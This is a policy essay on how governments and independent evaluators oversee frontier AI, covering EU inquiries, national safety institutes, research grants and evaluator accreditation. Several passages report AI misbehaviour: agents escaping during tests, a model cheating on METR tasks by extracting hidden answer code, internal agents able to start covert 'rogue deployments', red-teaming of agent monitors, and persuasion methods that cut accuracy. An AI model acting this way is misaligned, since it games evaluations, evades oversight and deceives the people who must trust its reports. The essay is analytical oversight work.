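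In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). These requests may have been a second round or part of the round that began in August.

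On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

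The Commission may not win such a case. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument has some force, because a company can hardly assess an advanced model's risks properly if it starts only at launch. But if a court accepted the companies' reading, the AI Office would have little power over the stage at which these agents escaped. British MPs have proposed controls on training and internal use, which would cover that stage.

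Politics may also affect what the Commission does. The US government has objected to the code, and Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. In a letter sent before August, civil society groups and researchers urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

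### Whether companies are candid with a body that can fine them

For the first year the AI Office relied mainly on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and companies discuss how to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission still describes these as its "first tool of choice" and says it will use its powers where the dialogues are not enough. Mätzler found the office's approach before August "very cooperative", though the office could not yet fine companies during that year. This shows that a future regulator can have a friendly relationship with companies, but not that the companies told the office everything.

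The threat of fines may make companies more guarded, as a British duty to hand over models might. But under the Act the Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading information, which the UK institute cannot do. The AI Office can therefore probably expect accurate answers to its questions. It is less likely to hear about a problem it does not know to ask about, such as an engineer's suspicion that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

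Companies give the UK institute some of this help unprompted, including special versions of models without safeguards. The Commission's account of the AI Office's first year mentions dialogues with companies and information from them, but describes access for evaluations only as one of the new powers. British proposals would separate the tester from the regulator, partly to protect such cooperation. The AI Office has separate teams for safety and compliance, but they work in the same organisation, so a company cannot safely assume that they do not talk to each other.

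The 2026 incidents do not yet settle the matter. OpenAI made its disclosure before the Commission could fine anyone, and Hugging Face might have revealed the attack anyway. How quickly companies report the next escape will be a better test, especially if no outsider has noticed it.

The Commission could promise a much smaller penalty to an AI company that reports an incident promptly and shares its records, and a larger one to a company that hides it. In cartel cases it already spares the first company to confess from a fine, because it would otherwise struggle to learn about secret agreements. The AI Act already requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. If OpenAI and Anthropic end up paying as much as a company that had kept quiet, others will have less reason to report incidents.

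## Universities as hosts, partners and grant holders

Academics led the drafting of the EU's code of practice, but the AI Office has its own staff to test models. Other governments leave more of the scientific work to universities. Singapore put its whole institute inside a university, while Canada, India and France divide the work among existing research organisations. Britain's institute does its own testing and pays outside researchers to study problems it considers important.

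### Singapore's institute inside a university

In May 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had opened in 2022, its AI safety institute. According to the institute's *About Us*, the centre does the technical work in partnership with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. IMDA also develops policy and deals with other governments, which a university could not easily do on the state's behalf.

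IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre with a S$50 million grant. The grant also pays for work outside AI safety, such as running a place where businesses can try out data-sharing technology, so the institute's own budget must be smaller.

The centre's research interests include designing safer models, but most of its published work is on testing. It translated safety benchmarks with Japan's institute and worked with Canada's to study whether AI judges mark answers consistently in different languages. It also worked with South Korea's institute to test whether agents leak data during routine tasks, and led the multilingual half of the international network's 2025 exercise on agents. Multilingual testing is a sensible speciality for a small country with four official languages, because a model that behaves well in English may not do so in Tamil or Malay.

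### Canada, India and France

Canada's institute is an office in the federal industry department that coordinates policy and international work, while other organisations do the research. It started in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes two streams of research. In the first, academics propose projects to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that funds research. In the second, the government chooses projects and works on them with the National Research Council, a federal agency. The second stream had 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous agents.

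CIFAR gets more than half of the money, C$27 million up to March 2029, according to the department's *Grants and Contributions* record. It calls its programme independent, but the programme's leaders still have priorities. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the co-directors would initially favour known and emerging risks over the possible threat to human survival from far more intelligent AI.

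*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Ten received C$100,000 each for one year. The other two are longer collaborations, one on AI-generated evidence in court and one on models that handle some dialects badly. At that pace CIFAR would award less than half of its C$27 million by 2029, though new programmes usually start slowly.

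The early work includes a comparison by the Vector Institute in Toronto of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Mila in Montreal is developing safeguards for companion chatbots, and another project, CIPHER, is building a system to help civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation. In June 2026 the government pledged C$50 million for the institute in its new AI strategy (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*).

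India's institute has a government hub, and its "spokes" are universities, companies and other partners. Each partner sets up a dedicated cell to do the work allocated to it, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that summarised the 2025 call for partners. India's government therefore has more control over these partners' research than Canada's government has over CIFAR's.

The IndiaAI Mission, the national programme that runs the hub, had already chosen eight projects on responsible AI. It added five more in October 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). In one of the new projects, a university institute in Dharwad and the company Globals ITES are building a tool that tests language models for security weaknesses. Tech Observer reported that the mission has ₹103.7 billion over five years. This also pays for computing power and new Indian models, so it does not show how much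 the safety institute receives.

France's INESIA coordinates existing public bodies and has no separate legal status. These bodies include Inria, the national research institute for computer science, and LNE, the national measurement laboratory, which already tested products such as medical devices. France thus got experienced researchers and testers without recruiting new staff, but they still work for organisations with other duties.

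### The UK institute's grants

The UK's AI Security Institute has run three grant schemes. The first gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how society could withstand failures of AI in systems such as finance, healthcare and transport. The second, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 and offers between £50,000 and £200,000 for research within the institute's remit, according to its *Grants* page.

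The largest is the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 to fund alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. Governments, charities and companies contribute to the fund, which grew from £15 million to £27 million by February 2026. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and some researchers also get free computing power.

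The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains how the selection works:

1. The institute publishes its research priorities, and researchers submit short proposals.
2. Institute experts, called research sponsors, review the proposals and help shortlisted applicants improve them over several weeks.
3. A panel that excludes these sponsors assesses the full applications.
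4. Each organisation that contributes money may also score applications by its own criteria.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for alignment research funding, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Some recipients come from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are studying how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control.

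Canada funded four more projects within the scheme, at C$165,000 each for a year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). In one that could be directly useful to government testers, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working out how to estimate the chance of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never reveal them.

The AI Security Institute announced the first winners only in February 2026 and recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, so many have yet to finish. It had planned another round for that summer. By August, it said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but that it expected to offer other academic grants.

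| | Budget | Who sets the questions | Who may publish | Work by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | S$50 million for the whole Digital Trust Centre | IMDA and the centre | Not given | Joint tests with other institutes |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million pledged in June 2026 | Academics through CIFAR, and the government through the National Research Council | Not given | At least 16 CIFAR projects and 13 with the council |
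| India | Part of the IndiaAI Mission's budget | Mostly the government | Not given | 13 projects chosen by October 2025 |
| France | No separate figure at launch | The government and the member bodies | Not given | Joint tests with the international network, and a proposal on evaluation methods |
| UK grants | £27 million for the Alignment Project, from many funders | The institute sets priorities and researchers propose projects | Decided case by case | More than 60 alignment projects and 20 on society's resilience |

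### A joint study of political persuasion

The UK institute also does research as an equal partner with universities. Its best-known joint study tested how well chatbots can change people's political opinions. The team released it in July 2025, and the journal *Science* published it on 4 December.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how much they agreed with several statements about a political issue before and after discussing it with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

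The researchers tested different models, instructions and training methods to find out what made chatbots persuasive. One method used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
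|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message it had written | 3.6 |
| A reward model, with open models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each voter, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, had little effect. Packing the conversation with information worked much better, and was also more effective than storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values, which campaigners often recommend. However, the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

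Training a larger model increased persuasiveness less than adjusting an existing one. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different final training differed by 3.5 points. With a reward model, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A government that watched only the largest models would therefore miss some of the danger.

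The experiments do not show that a chatbot could swing an election. The researchers paid people to take part, whereas a voter at home can close the chat, and a shift on a survey scale may not change a vote. However, a month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

The models were also from early 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports newer experiments in which AI was more persuasive than human experts, including four world champion debaters.

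### What each side contributed

Five of the study's ten authors worked at the UK institute, and two of those, Kobi Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield, were also at Oxford. The other five came from Oxford, the London School of Economics (LSE), Stanford and MIT. Hackenburg led the work with Ben Tappin of the LSE, and Summerfield and MIT's David Rand were the senior authors. Oxford described Hackenburg as one of its doctoral students, so part of the government's contribution was also a student's research.

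The universities brought specialists in persuasion experiments, including Tappin, Rand and Stanford's Luke Hewitt. The team had to run 19 models and retrain several of them, and the institute probably did much of this engineering. Neither side could easily have done the study alone. The institute also gained outside co-authors and journal reviewers, who could challenge its methods in a way that readers of its own reports cannot.

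### Secrecy and publication

The persuasion study was relatively easy to publish because it used models that were already public, so the team had no unreleased product to protect. But the team had to accept that a propagandist could learn from the paper how to make a cheap model more persuasive.

Universities would find it harder to join the institute's tests of unreleased models. Academics need publications to get jobs, and doctoral students need a thesis that examiners can read. A company may want the results kept confidential for months, and some findings about weapons or hacking may have to stay secret permanently.

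Researchers funded by the Alignment Project own what they invent, while the fund gets a free worldwide licence to use it, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Any limits on publication depend on the project and its funder, and the institute tells applicants to check with the funder before they release results. It would be better to agree these limits before a university hires anyone. For example, a funder could have 60 days to ask for dangerous details to be removed, after which the researchers could publish.

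Canada's division of labour may create a similar problem inside its own institute. In October 2026 Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security, agreeing to explore staff exchanges and joint evaluations, and to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Officials can read such reports, but most of the academics whom CIFAR funds probably cannot. Without access to information about the worst problems, these academics may study less urgent ones.

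### Competition for researchers and computing power

Companies can offer researchers higher salaries and far more computing power than universities can. Robert Asselin, who heads a group of 15 Canadian research universities, told University Affairs that its members were competing with American technology giants "spending a lot of money on AI on a daily basis". Canada's new strategy includes about 70 more research chairs, which give academics a longer-term reason to stay.

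British grants help more with computing power. Amazon offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which lets academics run experiments that their universities could not afford. But the grants are too short to cover a four-year doctorate, so they do little to stop researchers from leaving for companies afterwards. A scientist who leaves a university for the institute can do valuable work for the government but no longer trains students.

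### Grants that companies help to pay for

OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its funding. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support it. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Companies profit from safer AI, so it is reasonable for them to pay for some of the research.

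Every funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a company could favour projects that improve its existing methods over ones that might show those methods cannot work. Nothing suggests that any company has done this, but a researcher who wants a grant may avoid the second kind anyway. The UK institute could remove the temptation by pooling the companies' money and letting only public bodies and independent academics score the bids.

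Bias could come from the project's advisers as well as from companies. Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, was among the first winners. The institute's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest during assessment, and the board may have had no say in choosing the winners.

### Government influence over a small field

A government can also steer research without rejecting any proposals. If the largest grants are for alignment, ambitious students will study alignment, and fewer will study how AI affects workers or minorities. The UK institute accepts proposals outside its listed priorities, but they must still fit the scheme's aims.

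Differences between countries reduce this danger. CIFAR funds work on discrimination and dialects, and Singapore's institute studies emotional dependence on AI. But research may become less varied as these bodies pool their funds. CIFAR's programme set out to favour nearer-term risks, but a year later it was paying for alignment research through the British scheme. Canada reserved its contribution for Canadian researchers, but Britain had set the priorities.

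### Should the UK institute fund research?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should not become a research funder. They argue that its technical staff are its most important asset and that it must not overstretch them, so it should concentrate on work that only it can do. They propose that it develop a research agenda with the research agency ARIA, helping to choose the priorities and lending its experts.

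They make the argument briefly and do not discuss the grants the institute already gives. Grant-making takes time from experts who could often be testing models instead, and the Alignment Project shows how much. Experts had to assess more than 800 proposals and then work with 101 applicants for several weeks each. The institute also expects regular progress meetings with the winners, typically monthly.

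The case for funding research is that testing can reveal that a model is dangerous without showing how to make it safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", DIGIT reported. The institute's testers see early how models fail, so they are well placed to suggest what researchers should work on. Its reputation also helped attract £12 million from new partners and other funders within seven months.

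Both sides want the institute's experts to influence what gets funded. They disagree mainly about who should run the scheme, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri have the better argument on that question. Checking budgets, drawing up contracts and paying universities every month does not require an expert in AI safety. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, already does this for thousands of projects and belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition. UKRI may be a safer choice than ARIA, whose chair accepted a role with Anthropic.

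The institute would then write the research questions, comment on the shortlist and work closely with a few teams whose results it needs. It would lose some contact with the other researchers, and a general funder might take longer to make awards. But its experts would have more time for testing and for joint studies like the one on persuasion, and academics who criticised the institute would not have to ask it for their next grant.

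## Independent evaluators and the proposal to accredit them in Britain

The UK institute also funds METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents and is one of the independent evaluators that test models alongside governments. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that Britain accredit its own evaluators and help them win public contracts.

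### Who pays the evaluators

Companies still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Developers carried out 68% of these evaluations. Few outside organisations were involved, the same ones worked for several developers, and some took money from companies whose models they helped evaluate.

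METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. It also has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office on how to assess loss of control. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it does use large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. In August 2026 it announced that donors had promised about $71 million in six months.

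Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting whether models deceive their users and developers, by contrast became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. This is an American type of company that pursues a public purpose as well as profit. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a non-profit could not grow fast enough to meet the demand for its work. It raised money from investors and now sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents. To protect its purpose, it reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders, and it plans to reserve another when the board grows.

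Apollo still evaluates frontier companies' models, so it may one day test a model from a company that also buys its software. Accountants have had the same conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Apollo has put its product in a separate team, but losing a customer would still hurt the whole company.

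### What they test and how they get access

Independent evaluators and governments often test the same model for the same dangers. The evaluator Irregular tests models' hacking abilities, as the UK institute does, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without the usual restrictions, along with the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. This is comparable to the access the UK institute gets.

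METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it has a 50% chance of completing. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures but considered none of them reliable.

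METR carried out the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions at their request (METR, 2026). OpenAI could still have legally blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

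Some of METR's other work examines companies more closely than most government testing does. For a report on risks from AI agents inside AI companies, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without anyone's knowledge. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Updates* also lists two three-week exercises in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. The staff found new weaknesses in both exercises.

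Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators usually have only the same access as ordinary customers, and that early access rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. Companies sometimes change a model during the tests without telling the evaluators, which can make earlier results useless.

In September 2026 Apollo Research called for "embedded evaluators" with the same access as employees. On its blog, it argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument for access during training, but evaluators who work among a company's staff for months may start to share the staff's assumptions.

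An independent evaluator can keep its access to new models when a government body loses it. METR, an American charity, published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. At the time, the White House was trying to keep new models from the British government's institute, which had apparently not received Opus 5.5.

### Inspect, the shared testing software

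The UK institute's grant to METR is probably less important to evaluators as a group than Inspect, its free testing software. Anyone can use Inspect or change its code. A typical test works like this:

1. The tester supplies a set of tasks and a way to recognise success.
2. The tester decides how the model will attempt them, including its instructions, its tools and how many steps it may take.
3. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, runs the tools and collects the answers.
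4. A program or a second AI model marks the answers.
5. Inspect saves a log of each attempt, which other people can read.

UK AISI's *Inspect* explains that users can add their own components to the software, such as a new scoring method. Apollo Research had built its own software and run tens of thousands of test samples on it, but switched to Inspect in November 2024 after a three-month trial. One reason, according to its *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, was to avoid solving problems that others had already solved. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect and told the AI Security Institute that the software was "absolutely central" to its evaluations.

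Users also share ready-made tests through a library called Inspect Evals. The UK institute, the US centre and METR all use it, according to *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal by its maintainers. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* says the UK institute helped to create the library, which now belongs to a small London non-profit. Anyone who finds a fault in a test can upload the log to show the maintainers what went wrong.

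Shared software makes results easier to compare. If two laboratories write their own code for the same benchmark, one may word the questions differently or mark the answers more strictly, so an apparent difference between two models may come from the code. With Inspect, laboratories can exchange code and settings and read each other's logs.

Testers who share software still have to choose the same settings and agree on what counts as success. METR got three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of attempts, and no software could have determined which was right. If a bug in a shared tool made models look safer than they were, several testers would also get the same wrong answer and might take their agreement as confirmation. It would be sensible to repeat the most important results with different software.

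### How the November proposal would work

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry's standard tool, because it reduces costs for new firms. They also propose something more ambitious, which they call "sovereign assurance". They expect some uses of AI, particularly in critical national infrastructure, to need testing by highly competent domestic firms. The institute would help define the requirements, and the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) would certify firms that met them. Government buyers would then have a list of suitable suppliers, and the firms could use the certificate to win private customers.

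Suppose a publicly owned electricity operator wanted an AI agent to schedule repairs and needed to know whether an attacker could trick the agent into switching off a substation. The institute might require testers to have security-cleared staff, a closed test network and complete records. UKAS would inspect firms against these requirements and recheck them periodically. The operator would then hire an approved firm, and would not need its own experts to judge testers.

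UKAS normally accredits organisations that test or certify other people's products. Its approval would therefore apply to the testing firm and would not show that the agent was safe.

The proposal's best feature is that the buyer would pay for the test. A buyer has more reason than a developer to want faults found before signing a contract, though a manager who has already promised ministers the new system may be less keen. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the plan would take the institute beyond its present remit and would need a political decision.

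The requirements would also have to define what counts as a domestic firm. The proposal names Apollo as part of Britain's testing industry, but Apollo now has an American legal form, outside investors and an office in San Francisco.

### Why the government did not start with accreditation

A year earlier, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) had compared accreditation with two other ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, which covers any service that checks whether an AI system is trustworthy.

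| Option | What someone would check | The government's view in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills and qualifications | Most promising, after work on ethics and skills |
| Certification of procedures | A particular method, such as a bias audit | Too early; slow, costly and hard to update |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Too early; too few standards to check firms against |

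Officials worried that certifying procedures could suggest agreement among experts where there was none. They also noted that a comparable scheme for cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average, by which time a method for testing AI agents could be out of date.

UKAS was already running a pilot to accredit bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. This is different from evaluating AI models, because a company can have excellent management procedures and still not know whether its model can break into a network.

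The government counted 524 firms in the British assurance market, which employed about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI fell. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give nearly £20 billion by 2030, five years earlier. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people, including those in government institutes, work full time on testing frontier AI for safety, so few of these firms can be doing the kind of work METR does. Most must be selling other services, such as checking a recruitment tool for bias, and would need different requirements.

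The roadmap's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is meant to produce new ways to test highly capable AI, with a first round of applications planned for spring 2026. The fund addresses the main obstacle to accreditation, which is the shortage of reliable methods, though METR alone raised several times as much in six months. The government also promised a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need. By June 2026 BCS, the professional body for computing, was leading the consortium's work on professional standards, while the UK institute and the National Physical Laboratory worked on innovation and measurement, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

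The government was right that nobody could yet accredit a firm as competent to test frontier models in general. But UKAS could begin with checks that do not depend on unsettled science, such as whether a firm keeps proper records, discloses its clients and protects confidential material. Security is a concern, since thieves stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, though the key gave access only to models that were already public. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators founded in December 2025, has written a first standard that covers conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on results. UKAS could add particular kinds of test as the methods for those tests became settled.

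Even limited accreditation could give the public too much confidence. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a post on an internet forum, objects that evaluators let companies carry on until someone proves a system dangerous, when companies should have to prove it safe. Only lawmakers, not evaluators, can decide where the burden of proof lies. But a company could advertise that an accredited firm had tested its model and found no problems, and many customers would take this to mean the model was safe.

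Accreditation could also be useful outside Britain. The EU code of practice requires signatories to get independent external evaluations, but allows for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. If the AI Office accepted British accreditation, a recognised list of evaluators would make it harder for companies to claim that they could not find one.

### Three ways to divide the testing

Accreditation would matter more under some arrangements than others. The table compares three.

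| Arrangement | Evaluators paid by those they judge | Accreditation before methods are mature | Competition for staff and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests what needs classified knowledge, and evaluators do the rest | A risk unless public money or a levy pays them | Can wait, because the government can choose evaluators project by project | Moderate |
| Government checks the evaluators | The most serious weakness | Needed from the start | Lowest, but the checkers must be experts |
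| Government does most testing itself | Largely avoided | Largely unnecessary | Highest |

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue for reserving classified work for government in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They ask who is able to design a given test, and then which of those people would be quick and independent enough to do it well. They recommend that government design tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the work may need secret information and deep access to the model. For tests of whether a model helps people misuse published biology, they recommend that government fund several outside groups and perhaps require companies to develop tests as well.

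They recommend the same for many tests of hacking, and warn against overestimating how much of this work is secret. On that view, the UK institute could hand over much of the work. It already shares some, having built Zero Energy with a private security firm.

Outside groups would still need access to models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes negotiate that access for them, so that evaluators depend less on contracts with AI companies. This would have helped little in September 2026, when the UK institute could not itself get access to the newest American models.

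Brundage and colleagues prefer to have government check the evaluators. Private auditors would examine whole companies, including their security and internal use of AI. A body with government backing would set standards, inspect the auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. They argue that governments cannot match private salaries or adapt quickly enough to do the audits themselves, and that splitting the work stops any one institution from gaining too much power. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that might get business from such a system. Their point about power is still good, given how secretive American testing has become.

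Aviation shows how delegating safety checks could fail. The US regulator gradually delegated so much work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two crashes then killed 346 people. A government that only reads auditors' reports may lose the ability to tell when the reports are wrong, so it would need testers of its own who could repeat some of the auditors' work.

Evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they assess is harder to fix. Auditors in other industries often limit the share of their income that comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. A specialist evaluator could hardly stay within those limits, because there are so few frontier AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pay into a common fund. This would weaken the financial link between each company and its evaluator,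 provided the companies did not control how the fund was spent. A compulsory levy would be safer, because a company that disliked a report could not stop paying.

If government did most of the testing itself, developers would not be paying their own evaluators. But Britain would then rely on one institution, whose testing and access to models were both interrupted in 2026. That institution would also have to hire many of the few people who can do this work, leaving fewer outsiders to check its results. Evaluators already struggle to recruit. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an older post about METR's finances, Elizabeth Barnes complained of "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

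The best of these arrangements for Britain is for the institute to keep the classified work, pay outside evaluators to do more of the unclassified work and repeat a sample of their tests. This arrangement could start before UKAS had a full accreditation scheme, and the repeated tests would help show which methods were ready for accreditation.

Public procurement could solve part of the access problem. The Commons business committee wants independent verification of safety claims. Making this a general duty on developers would need a law, but a government department can already set conditions in its own contracts. It could award them only to companies that agree to admit an evaluator chosen by the department, provide a version of the model without safeguards where the test needs one, and let the evaluator publish its conclusions once the developer has had time to fix any faults.
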